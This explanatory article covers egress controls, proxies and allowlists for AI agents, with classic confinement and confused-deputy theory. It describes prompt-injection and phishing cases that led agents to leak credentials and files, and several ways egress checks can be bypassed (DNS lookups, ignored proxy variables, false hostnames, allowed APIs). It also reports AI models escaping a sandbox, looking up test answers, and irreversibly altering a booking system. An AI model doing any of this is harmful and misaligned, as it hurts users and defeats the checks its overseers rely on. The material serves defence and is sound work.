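# Network egress controls and monitored channels for AI agents

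## What egress controls and monitored channels are for

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, to work through many steps on its own. Its deployer is whoever runs it and decides what it may reach, such as a company, a private user or a laboratory testing a model. Deployers usually run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. But very little useful work can be done entirely inside a sandbox, because the agent has to fetch things and deliver results. A connection that lets it do so can also let it leak a secret or take an action nobody wanted. Network egress controls limit which connections the agent can use. Monitored channels are the connections that the deployer leaves open and watches.

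### One agent and its routes out

Take a coding agent that a company has assigned to a software project. It picks up a bug report, installs the packages the project depends on, edits the code, runs the tests, submits the change for review (a "pull request") and files a ticket about a second bug it noticed on the way. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security design for agents of this kind on the company's code-hosting service. The design assumes that an agent will try to communicate over channels nobody intended and will abuse the legitimate ones. On that assumption the deployer needs a full list of the ways the agent can affect anything outside its sandbox:

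1. Shell commands, and any program those commands start, can open network connections to a package registry, to the code host or to any other machine.
2. Each call to a remotely hosted model sends part of the agent's working material to the model's provider.
3. Connectors act on the agent's requests. Many agents reach ticket trackers, databases and chat systems through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. These servers often run outside the sandbox, with network access and passwords of their own.
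4. A search or page-fetching tool sends out queries and addresses, and both can contain data.
5. Pull requests, comments and tickets land where other people read them and where automated systems may act on them.
6. Files stay behind in the project folder. A developer who later runs a script from that folder runs it with the developer's own access.
7. The agent writes to its user, sometimes to ask for permission.
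8. If the deployer lets the agent control a screen, it can do whatever the open applications can do.
9. Its work has side effects, such as load on a shared machine, that somebody else could observe.

Egress is traffic that leaves the agent's environment. Downloading a package, calling a model and running a search all involve egress. An egress control is a rule, enforced outside the agent, that determines which outbound traffic may pass. In a typical example, OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, under a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026). An instruction in the agent's prompt to stay off certain sites is not an egress control, because it works only if the agent complies.

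A monitored channel is a route that the agent is allowed to use, while software or people record and check its traffic. GitHub's workflows use this approach for filing tickets. The agent can only stage its updates, not write them to the project directly. Once it has finished, GitHub's software discards the kinds of update that the workflow's author did not permit, caps the number of updates (for example, at three pull requests per run) and removes secrets and unwanted links. OpenAI's logs record which requests the network proxy allowed or denied. A proxy is an intermediary that receives the agent's requests and forwards those that the policy allows.

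A direct action is an operation the agent carries out with its own tools, such as installing a package or creating a ticket. An indirect action is an effect the agent brings about by getting a person or another system to act. One ticket can involve both. Creating it is a direct action, which the deployer can block. If the ticket asks a maintainer to open a firewall port and the maintainer does so, the open port is an indirect action, and rules on the agent's own traffic don't apply to what the maintainer does.

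### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, sorts the risks of its agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attacks. User misuse can be malicious or careless. A user may ask the agent to get round a check they find annoying, or have it run a destructive command they don't understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. Outside attackers work through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses. Their methods include prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI reads, intended to redirect it) and conventional attacks on the software around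 the model.

The same network boundary applies whether a request began with a user, a model or an attacker, because it acts on the request regardless of the reason behind it. If a credential (a key, token or password that gives its holder authority at a service) never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there.

In February 2026, a researcher on an internal Anthropic security exercise phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told Claude to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. The case is hard to classify because the attacker was an outsider but the instruction came from a legitimate user. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user intends, and here the user had typed the request. The company concluded that only the environment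 could have stopped the theft, with egress controls that block the transmission whatever its purpose and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach. Twenty-five runs of one prompt give little idea of how often such attacks succeed in general, but the argument doesn't depend on the rate.

The boundary does not prevent harm that never crosses it, such as an agent wrecking the files in its own project folder. It may also not prevent harm at a destination the agent is supposed to reach. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. It needed access to the booking system to book classes, so a rule about destinations would have allowed all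 of this. Preventing it would have required a rule about operations, preferably enforced by the booking system itself.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

According to Anthropic, training, system prompts and classifiers (small models that flag suspicious behaviour) shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment limits what it is able to do. OpenAI's manual for Codex, *Agent approvals & security*, makes a similar distinction between the sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask.

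Safeguards that rely on judgment, whether a model's or a person's, can work very well and still fail some of the time. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Its automatic reviewer of agent actions catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour before it takes effect. Human review is also imperfect. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw. A boundary can help by reducing the number of requests. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

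Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that controls should be enforced outside the agent, because an agent that others can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks. A rule at a network choke point holds regardless of the agent's prompt or weights. A mistake in a fixed rule can let the same traffic through every time, but an engineer can find and repair it. That is better than having a model that misbehaves once in a thousand tries for reasons nobody can locate.

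Egress controls and monitored channels do not make training redundant. Tran and colleagues concede that connectivity rules can keep an agent from reaching an unapproved endpoint but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. Much of what an agent does within the boundary still depends on its own judgement.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were studying how to let a program do its work without leaking data long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that belongs to someone else. Even if the system prevents the service from accessing anything the customer didn't provide, the service can still pass the data it received to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong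 answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

He listed the leaks he could think of and sorted the channels into three kinds. Storage channels are places the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. His example was the bill, which the owner must receive and the service can use to encode data. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a service might vary its load on the machine while another program measures the machine's performance. For the coding agent, a shared folder is a storage channel, the ticket is a legitimate channel, and the load it puts on a shared server is a covert channel.

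Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This would be sufficient for confinement, but he dismissed it as "quite impractical". A coding agent under that rule could not install a package or file a ticket. His second rule lets a confined program call other programs if each of them is either trusted or confined as well. An agent in a tight sandbox is therefore not confined in Lampson's sense if it can call a connector, such as an MCP server, that is neither trusted nor confined.

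For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, which means that the customer determines everything the program puts into them. For instance, the customer would work out the bill in advance, as on a purchase order. Masking suits a ticket less well, because a deployer who had to determine its whole text would not need the agent to write it. The deployer can still narrow the channel. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. GitHub's limits on the kind and number of updates also narrow the channel, but a ticket with a few hundred words of free text has ample room for a password. Deployers need monitoring mainly because they cannot close the channel without giving up the work and cannot narrow it enough to rule out leaks.

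Covert channels are harder to close and, for most agents, less pressing. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in his 1975 reply to Lampson that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson acknowledged that a customer might settle for limiting the capacity of covert channels. An agent that can write free text into a public ticket has little need to signal through server load. A deployer should therefore deal with the ordinary, high-capacity channels first.

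### The reference monitor

Confinement addresses leaks, but an agent can also delete, overwrite or purchase things. An older idea, the reference monitor, applies to those actions. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, proposed it for computers shared by people with different security clearances. Protecting only the system's perimeter would not stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access, so Anderson's panel proposed that the system check every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The hardware and software that carry out these checks must meet three conditions. They must be tamper-proof, because otherwise their decisions can't be trusted. They must always be invoked, because any program that runs unchecked becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet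 the same standard. And they must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

Anderson applied the three conditions to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf with that check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Counting the whole operating system as the mechanism would not have met the conditions either, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The US government's catalogue of security controls still states the conditions almost word for word, in a control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but none of the catalogue's baselines requires that control.

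They are still a good test for an agent's egress controls, and "always invoked" is the condition that current products most visibly fail to meet. GitHub warns in its documentation that the firewall for Copilot, its coding assistant, applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or the setup steps that run beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox in Claude Code likewise covers shell commands and their subprocesses, while the built-in file tools and screen control have separate permissions. If that sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs the commands without it, though an administrator can change the setting so that the failure stops the work. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that egress controls must apply uniformly to browsing,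 APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service), messaging, email and the shell. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one interface restricted will use another.

How well a control resists tampering depends largely on where it runs. Anthropic runs Claude Code's network proxy outside the sandbox, out of reach of the commands it restricts. Anthropic also insists on restricting file and network access together, since an agent that can alter system files could use them to regain network access. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own machines and found that all four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who takes over that code therefore has the same privileges as the code enforcing the permissions.

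Keeping the mechanism small may be the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software under its products held up, while a proxy it had built failed. A program that compares a destination with a list can be short, but one that judges whether a ticket discloses too much probably needs a language model, which nobody can test completely. Tran and colleagues propose fixed rules for clear cases and a model for cases where context determines whether a request is appropriate. The fixed part can then stay small, but the component that sorts requests between the two becomes part of the mechanism and must also meet Anderson's conditions.

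## How an outbound request is allowed or blocked

Suppose the coding agent runs a command that fetches something from GitHub. In a well-built sandbox, the command cannot contact GitHub directly. It sends the request through a proxy, which checks the hostname against an allowlist, looks up the address, opens a connection, forwards the request and writes a log entry. Products differ in two important ways, the order of these steps and how much of the request the proxy can read.

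Researchers have published little on how agents' outbound requests are allowed or blocked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper in its network egress control category. Most of the public detail is in vendors' manuals and the technical reports of teams that train models.

### A single route out

Most command-line tools will use a proxy if an environment variable names one, but programs don't have to read the variable. In *Connection Escrow*, Gopalakrishna (2026) tested what happens when that variable is the only control. The proxy blocked the agent's ordinary web request, but a second connection, made without reading the variable, reached the forbidden service and delivered its data.

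A sandbox can force traffic through a proxy by removing every other route out. On Linux, Claude Code starts each sandboxed command in a network namespace (a private set of network interfaces) with no outside connection, and runs the proxy on the host machine. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, Docker containers have networking disabled and pass their requests over a private socket, while virtual machines have no network device, according to *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a component that reads the packets a sandbox tries to send and creates new ones only for traffic the policy allows.

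Tools that ignore the proxy variable then stop working, even when their destination is on the allowlist. Anthropic lists plain SSH (remote login) and most database drivers as examples. A developer who needs such a tool can exempt it from Claude Code's sandbox, but the exempted command runs with the developer's full access and no proxy.

An enforcer on the same machine can also identify the program that opened the connection. OpenShell's rules list the programs that may connect to each destination. OpenShell takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each program's file at first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. A proxy elsewhere on the network can often identify only the sandbox the request came from, and neither type of enforcer can determine why the agent made the request.

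### Name lookup

Computers connect to numeric addresses, so a hostname such as api.github.com has to be translated into one. The proxies in Claude Code and OpenShell do this themselves, and only after the hostname has passed the allowlist check.

The order matters because a lookup is an outbound message. It travels through a chain of servers to one controlled by the domain's owner, who can read the names that people look up under that domain. An agent that can look up any name can therefore pass small amounts of data to an outsider without opening a connection. Gopalakrishna's system lets agents send lookups only to the deployer's own name server, so they cannot query an outsider's server directly. But the deployer's server passes on queries it cannot answer, and Gopalakrishna concedes that a lookup of an outsider's name still reaches the outsider. If the proxy checks the allowlist first,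 nobody looks up the unlisted name.

The proxy also has to check the address that a domain name resolves to. The owner of a name can point it at an address inside the deployer's own network, such as that of the metadata service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The proxy can often reach such addresses even though the agent can't. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, unless the deployer has listed the address too.

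### Addresses, hostnames and requests

A rule can refer to an IP address, a hostname, or the method and path of a web request.

Address rules are the easiest to enforce, because any firewall can read a packet's destination and encryption doesn't hide it. But they work poorly for outside services. Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that these services are identified by name and their addresses change. Many unrelated sites also share addresses, so a rule that allows traffic to one site allows traffic to the others at the same address.

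A hostname rule identifies destinations by name, as people usually do. The enforcer reads the name from the request to the proxy or from the opening message of the encrypted connection. The client supplies the name in both cases, so it may be false. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's proxy relies on this name and by default does not decrypt traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist. A hostname rule also can't distinguish a download from an upload.

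Every web request has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting, and a path, which identifies the thing to read or change. Rules can use these to allow or block specific requests to a site. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes letting agents download packages for the Go programming language from a public mirror. For some tasks, the mirror also offered later versions of the project the agent had to work on, which could give away the answer. A hostname rule could only have allowed or blocked the whole mirror, so the training team placed rules that deny that project and its copies ahead of the rule that allows the mirror.

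| The rule refers to | The enforcer must read | It cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | The packet's destination | Sites that share an address |
| Hostname and port | The name the client supplies | Reading from writing, or one account from another |
| Method and path | The decrypted request | A harmless text from a harmful one |

Even the third kind of rule is too coarse for some services. With GraphQL, a common query language for web services, a request to read a record and a request to delete it can have the same method and path, because the operation is specified in the request body. OpenShell has a separate inspection mode that reads the operation's name from the body.

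### What decryption adds and what it costs

TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, hides a request's method and path from everything between the two ends of a connection. To read them, the proxy has to become one of the ends. It presents the agent's program with a certificate for api.github.com that it made itself, decrypts the request, applies the rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub. The program accepts this certificate only because the deployer has set the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority, the key that signs its certificates. OpenShell generates a new authority for every sandbox. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes having to install the proxy's authority in the operating system and again in the separate certificate stores that some programming languages keep.

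Besides allowing finer rules, decryption lets the proxy handle credentials. The agent's program sends a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key if the request is going to a host the deployer has named. This lets the program log in to a service without ever holding the key.

Decryption lets the proxy read everything the agent sends, including passwords and private data. The proxy also holds a key that lets it impersonate any site to that sandbox. An attacker who took over the proxy would gain both abilities. Decryption also breaks some connections, such as those where the server requires the client's own certificate. OpenShell allows exceptions for these, but its proxy then relays the traffic without reading it.

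Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to Azure's sandboxes, describes three levels of traffic inspection. Full inspection can enforce a default deny. Partial inspection can alter requests to selected hosts but doesn't support deny rules. With inspection off, traffic bypasses the policy. Microsoft advises customers to choose the lowest level that supports their rules, which for default deny is full inspection. Claude Code's hostname allowlist works without decrypting traffic, but it relies on the client to give the true hostname.

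### One policy and two requests

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* has a policy short enough to follow by hand. In plain terms it amounts to this:

```
Program:        /usr/bin/curl
Destination:    api.github.com, port 443
Methods:        GET, HEAD, OPTIONS
On violation:   block and log
All else:       deny
```

Curl is a command-line program for sending web requests. Suppose the agent uses it to read a test page on GitHub's API.

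1. Curl has no route to GitHub, so its request for a connection to api.github.com on port 443 goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the program, host and port with the policy. All three match.
3. It looks up the name and checks that the address is not one that OpenShell always blocks, such as the sandbox's own machine or the cloud metadata service.
4. It decrypts the request and finds the method GET, which the policy permits.
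5. It forwards the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection and passes the answer back.

Next the agent tries to create an issue, GitHub's word for a ticket, by sending a POST to the same host. The request passes the first three steps as before, but at the fourth the proxy finds that POST is not on the list. The proxy returns error 403 ("forbidden") with a message identifying the policy and the refused operation, and the request never reaches GitHub. The log entry records the method, the full path and the reason. Before the deployer loaded this policy, every request to GitHub failed at the second step, and the proxy could log only the program, host and port because it had not yet decrypted the request.

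The "block and log" line is easy to overlook, but without it OpenShell's request rules only log violations and still forward the traffic. This default is useful while a deployer is working out which rules an agent needs, and NVIDIA recommends starting with it. But if the deployer forgets to change the setting, the agent can still write despite a read-only policy.

The coding agent from the earlier example could not file its ticket under this policy unless the deployer allowed POST requests to the path for that one project's issues. Even then, the proxy would not check the ticket's text.

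### Who can change the policy

These controls fail if the agent can edit the policy. Some of Claude Code's settings are in the project folder, where the agent needs write access, so the sandbox blocks writes to those files but not to the rest of the folder. According to Anthropic, a command that could change the settings could grant itself permissions or add a program that Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox. The sandbox also blocks writes to shell startup files.

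People can widen the policy too. Claude Code merges the administrator's list of allowed domains with the developer's, so a developer can add domains unless the administrator locks the list. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may propose running it again outside. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs again without anyone's approval. Administrators can turn off this retry, and probably should if the sandbox is meant as a security boundary.

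The same concern applies to cloud permissions. Podala Narasimha recommends that a platform team control the link between an agent's account in the cluster and its cloud permissions. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own part of the cluster might raise its own privileges.

### A default-deny design for Kubernetes

Kubernetes is software that runs an organisation's programs, in units called pods, across a group of machines called a cluster. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 architecture is for agents that help operate a cluster by reading logs, restarting services and proposing changes. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls every tool the agent calls and every argument it passes to them.

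Pods start with no network access in either direction. The sample policy then allows outbound traffic to the cluster's name server, a gateway and one model endpoint. Sandboxes where the agent runs code it has written usually get no route to the outside. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person has to approve it.

The agent also has no route to the Kubernetes API server, the component that makes changes to the cluster. To restart a service, it has to call the gateway, which forwards permitted calls to tool servers that hold the credentials. The gateway checks both the choice of tool and its arguments. In the sample rules, an agent may ask to change how many copies of a service are running in production, but a person must approve the exact call, and the gateway always refuses to reduce the number to zero. A second rule, in the API server, also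 blocks reductions to zero in case someone has misconfigured the gateway. As printed, that rule covers only the agents' accounts, not the separate accounts the tool servers use. According to the design's text, the rules should cover both, so a deployer would need to change the sample before using it.

The network policy also has a gap, because it lets the agent look up any domain name, and the agent could leak small amounts of data through these DNS lookups. A deployer could limit lookups to the names the agent needs.

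Standard Kubernetes network rules work on IP addresses, so the design depends on an extension that accepts hostnames. Azure and Google offer such extensions, with limits such as Google's maximum of 50 IP addresses per hostname. Amazon's built-in network policy does not accept hostnames, so its customers have to add other software or force traffic through a proxy.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and no attempt to attack the design, so only argument supports it. The design also leaves open one route out that no network rule can close, because everything in the agent's working material goes to the model's provider.

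### Connection Escrow

An allowlist entry is a standing permission. When a Claude Code user approves a new host, the host stays allowed for the rest of the session, although in automatic mode an approval can cover a single command. In OpenShell, an approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. Gopalakrishna's Connection Escrow (October 2026) limits the approval to one connection.

When any program in a supervised pod tries to open a connection, a 98-instruction program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, before the machine sends any packets to the destination. It records the destination and the process that requested the connection, then redirects the connection to an interceptor on the same machine. The agent's program gets what looks like a normal connection. The interceptor identifies the pod and executable file responsible and reads the first bytes the program sends,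 which usually contain either the start of a web request or the hostname from an encrypted one.

The interceptor sends this record to a verifier, a separate service with its own signing key, which allows the connection, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. An approval contains the kernel's number for that connection and a fingerprint of the destination and the first bytes. The interceptor rejects an approval that is forged, expired, already used or meant for another connection. If no valid approval arrives by the deadline, the interceptor resets the connection. The agent cannot request its own approvals, because its connections to the verifier are held in the same way and the verifier always refuses them.

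Gopalakrishna's accuracy figures measure only whether the system carries out the verifier's decisions, not whether those decisions are right. The verifier comes with simple rules that the deployer can replace. The system passed all 36 checks in a suite that included forged, replayed and late approvals, as well as connections from child processes and renamed programs. On a one-machine cluster, six pods then opened 100 connections each, and the system held and released all 600. All of them went to a permitted service, so the test shows that the system does not lose legitimate traffic under load, but not how well it would catch bad connections. The same person wrote the system and the tests, which is another reason for caution.

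The delays were short:

| Setting | Median hold | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One connection at a time, no real network | 4.3 ms | 6.8 ms |
| 16 agents at once, no real network | 32 ms | 48 ms |
| Six pods on the cluster | 18 ms | 38 ms |

Evaluating the policy took 0.024 ms, and the exchange with the verifier took about half of the 4.3 ms. Few users would notice the delay, since an agent's tool calls often take at least hundreds of milliseconds. However, the one-second deadline in the tests was far too short for a person to read a request and decide. With a much longer deadline, some programs would time out before the person decided.

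Once the interceptor has released a connection, the basic system does not inspect it again. An optional check reads the data inside the agent's own process, just before the encryption library encrypts it, so the connection stays encrypted from the agent to the real server and the enforcer needs no key. The first version of this check covered too little of each connection, and a test server received a secret that it should have blocked. The repaired version scores each piece of data as the program sends it, and stopped the same leak in three kinds of program. It reads only the first 16 kilobytes of each piece, so it can miss a secret further into a long one. It also reads from memory that the agent's code controls. Gopalakrishna therefore offers it as a defence against text that misleads an honest agent, and relies on the connection hold against hostile code. The prototype does not cover IPv6,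 the newer form of internet address, so a deployer would have to block that separately.

### What default deny costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affect agents' work. The researchers gave 12 coding agents 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three conditions: no restrictions, no administrator rights, and a strict policy. The strict policy forced all traffic through a proxy with a fixed list of 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only, and removed further privileges. Before each run, automatic probes checked that every block worked and that permitted operations still succeeded. The researchers discarded any sandbox that failed a probe.

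Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The network rules were probably not the main reason for the lower success rates. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, agents succeeded 72.5% of the time with no restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights, and 65.1% under the full policy. The network rules, read-only files and further loss of privileges together therefore lowered success by less than two points. The network rules alone made only one task impossible. For the other tasks that depended on an unlisted site, a listed site had an equivalent file.

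The proxy refused at least one connection in 500 of the 2,051 strict-policy runs with complete records, and those runs averaged more than ten refusals each. Few agents gave up. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source. This persistence was harmless here, but it makes logs harder to interpret. Podala Narasimha calls a spike in denied calls at the gateway a strong sign of an injection attempt. If gateway refusals resemble proxy refusals, ordinary work will also produce many such spikes.

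Davidovich and colleagues measured what the restrictions cost and did not test how much security they bought.

### The phishing exercise

The best argument for accepting this drawback may be a phishing exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that led it to send cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. The researcher's email included the prompt and looked like a request for a small favour ("can you run this for me?"). The prompt placed the harmful step among routine set-up steps and told Claude to encode the credentials before sending them. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same, and takes the case as an argument for blocks that apply regardless of intent.

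A default-deny policy would have blocked the request to the outside address at the hostname check, regardless of the encoding or whether the employee intended the request. The proxy would not have needed to decrypt anything.

When staff shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and could pick it up. The team added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent did.

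*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings in an agent's prompt with a domain allowlist. The agent summarised a web page that contained hidden instructions to send a secret to an outside server. With no defence, the secret got out in all 30 runs. Prompt warnings reduced this to 57% at best, and one form of warning had no effect. With the allowlist, the agent still tried to send the secret in every run, but the allowlist blocked every attempt. The agent used a small, older model, the secret was in plain view, and the destination was obviously external. Current models resist such instructions much better, so the leak rates don't apply to them. The allowlist result should still apply, because the block doesn't depend on the model.

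Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a deployer has to turn these blocks on. Even then, commands can read credential files unless the deployer lists those files as off limits. In ordinary interactive use, the first connection to a new host prompts the user for approval. In this exercise, that user was the employee the researcher had deceived. A stricter setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts without prompting the user, but it would still have let the credentials through if the address in the phishing prompt had been on the allowlist.

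## Why access to a site is access to everything the site can do

A hostname allowlist doesn't stop an agent from sending data to a listed host. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this in January 2026 on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the user's desktop, and by default that machine can send web requests only to listed domains. Anthropic's API is on the list because Cowork has to call the model to work. After a prompt injection, the agent sent files from the user's folder through that API to someone else's account.

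Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly. The proxy found the destination on the allowlist and forwarded the request. Anthropic's mistake was to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as a grant of capabilities, since an attacker can use any function that a listed domain offers. By allowing its own API, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to every account on it.

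### Three ordinary destinations

The coding agent from the earlier sections needs at least a code host, a package server and a model provider. What it can do at each depends on the service and on the credential it uses, but the following is typical:

| | Code host | Package server | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Public projects, and private ones the credential covers | Packages and their past versions | Model replies, and files stored in the account |
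| Write | Branches, comments and tickets | Files, if the server accepts uploads | Prompts and uploaded files |
| Publish | A public project or release | A package that other people install | Nothing public, but anyone with the account's key can fetch its files |
| Trigger | Automatic tests and builds, and emails to people following the project | A download from a public registry | Searches and page fetches from the provider's machines |

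A deployer usually allows each destination for one or two of its functions. The agent needs the package server to read packages and the provider to get replies, but allowing a hostname also allows everything else the site can do.

The bottom row is probably the easiest to forget. Many code hosts run a project's tests whenever someone submits a change. The agent's code then runs on a second machine, which may have open internet access and its own secrets, and none of that machine's traffic passes through the proxy around the agent's sandbox. Model providers' servers can also fetch things for customers. When Anthropic repaired Cowork, it blocked the request headers that would trigger these fetches.

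Reading from a site can also be dangerous. The Go package mirror in *Avalon-M1* could have exposed the answers to a training task. Anthropic also points out that checking a connector does not check the data that comes through it. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still deliver a project description containing hidden instructions.

An agent's access can also expand without any change to the allowlist. Anthropic warns that a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the deployer has approved it. So can any hosted service, for example by adding a file-sharing feature under a hostname the deployer has already allowed. A locally installed tool is easier to keep unchanged, because the deployer can read its code and pin its version.

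### The repair in Cowork

Anthropic put a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for that session. A request on behalf of any other account fails, even though it goes to the same destination.

The check would be hard to run on Anthropic's servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program, and an outsider's key is valid. The request can be identified as coming from the virtual machine only inside that machine. But a proxy inside the machine is closer to the code it restricts. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for Cowork, two operate outside the machine's kernel and would still work if an agent took full control of it. The new proxy presumably would not, so it protects better against a misled agent than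 against hostile code that has already taken over the machine.

Cowork was already keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine when this happened. That protects the user's keys from theft, but the outsider didn't need them. A deployer therefore has to control which accounts the agent can send data to, as well as which keys it can read. The gap exists at any service where strangers can open accounts, including most code hosts and cloud storage services. Closing it requires a rule based on how that particular service identifies accounts.

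### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for their purposes. The term dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in the compiler's home directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

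Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

The obvious patches don't work well. If the compiler refuses to write to the billing file, it can still overwrite other sensitive files in the directory, and somebody has to update it whenever a new one appears. If it refuses to write to the whole directory, it blocks people who have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy also noticed that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare later widened the compiler's permissions. To see this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, a deployer who adds a domain to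 an agent's allowlist would have to re-examine every tool the agent already has.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it would have nothing to give the compiler.

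Anthropic uses "capability" more loosely in the phrase "capability grant", to mean whatever a destination makes possible. An allowlist entry is close to the opposite of what Hardy wanted, because it names an entire service and doesn't specify whose authority the request will use there. Cowork's session token is somewhat closer to Hardy's idea, because the request now has to carry authority for one particular account.

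An agent is also a deputy. It has the user's authority over files and accounts, and it takes in the user's instructions and a stranger's web page as parts of the same text. A maintainer who carries out a request in an agent's ticket is a deputy too. Hardy's compiler was meant to use each authority for its proper purpose but had no way to specify which one it was using. An agent is a harder problem for deployers, because after a successful prompt injection it may correctly request the use of the user's authority for the attacker's purpose. Capabilities would not prevent that, since the agent would present the wrong one, but they would limit the damage to the things it had capabilities for. Most practical remedies also work by giving the agent less authority to misuse.

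### Credentials the agent never holds

A credential broker is a proxy that adds credentials to outgoing requests, as OpenShell's proxy does. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running one outside the sandbox. In a tutorial from ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, the agent reads an internal wiki through a credential broker, so its own container doesn't need a wiki token.

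Anthropic also describes an alternative that works without having the proxy decrypt traffic. The agent gets a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated connection itself. For example, the agent could send git commands to a tool server, which passes them to a git proxy on the host machine, and that proxy logs in to the code host. The tool can also offer far fewer functions than the service does, such as letting the agent submit a change but not delete a project. However, somebody has to write and maintain a tool for each service, and each tool is another program that has its own authority and takes requests from the agent.

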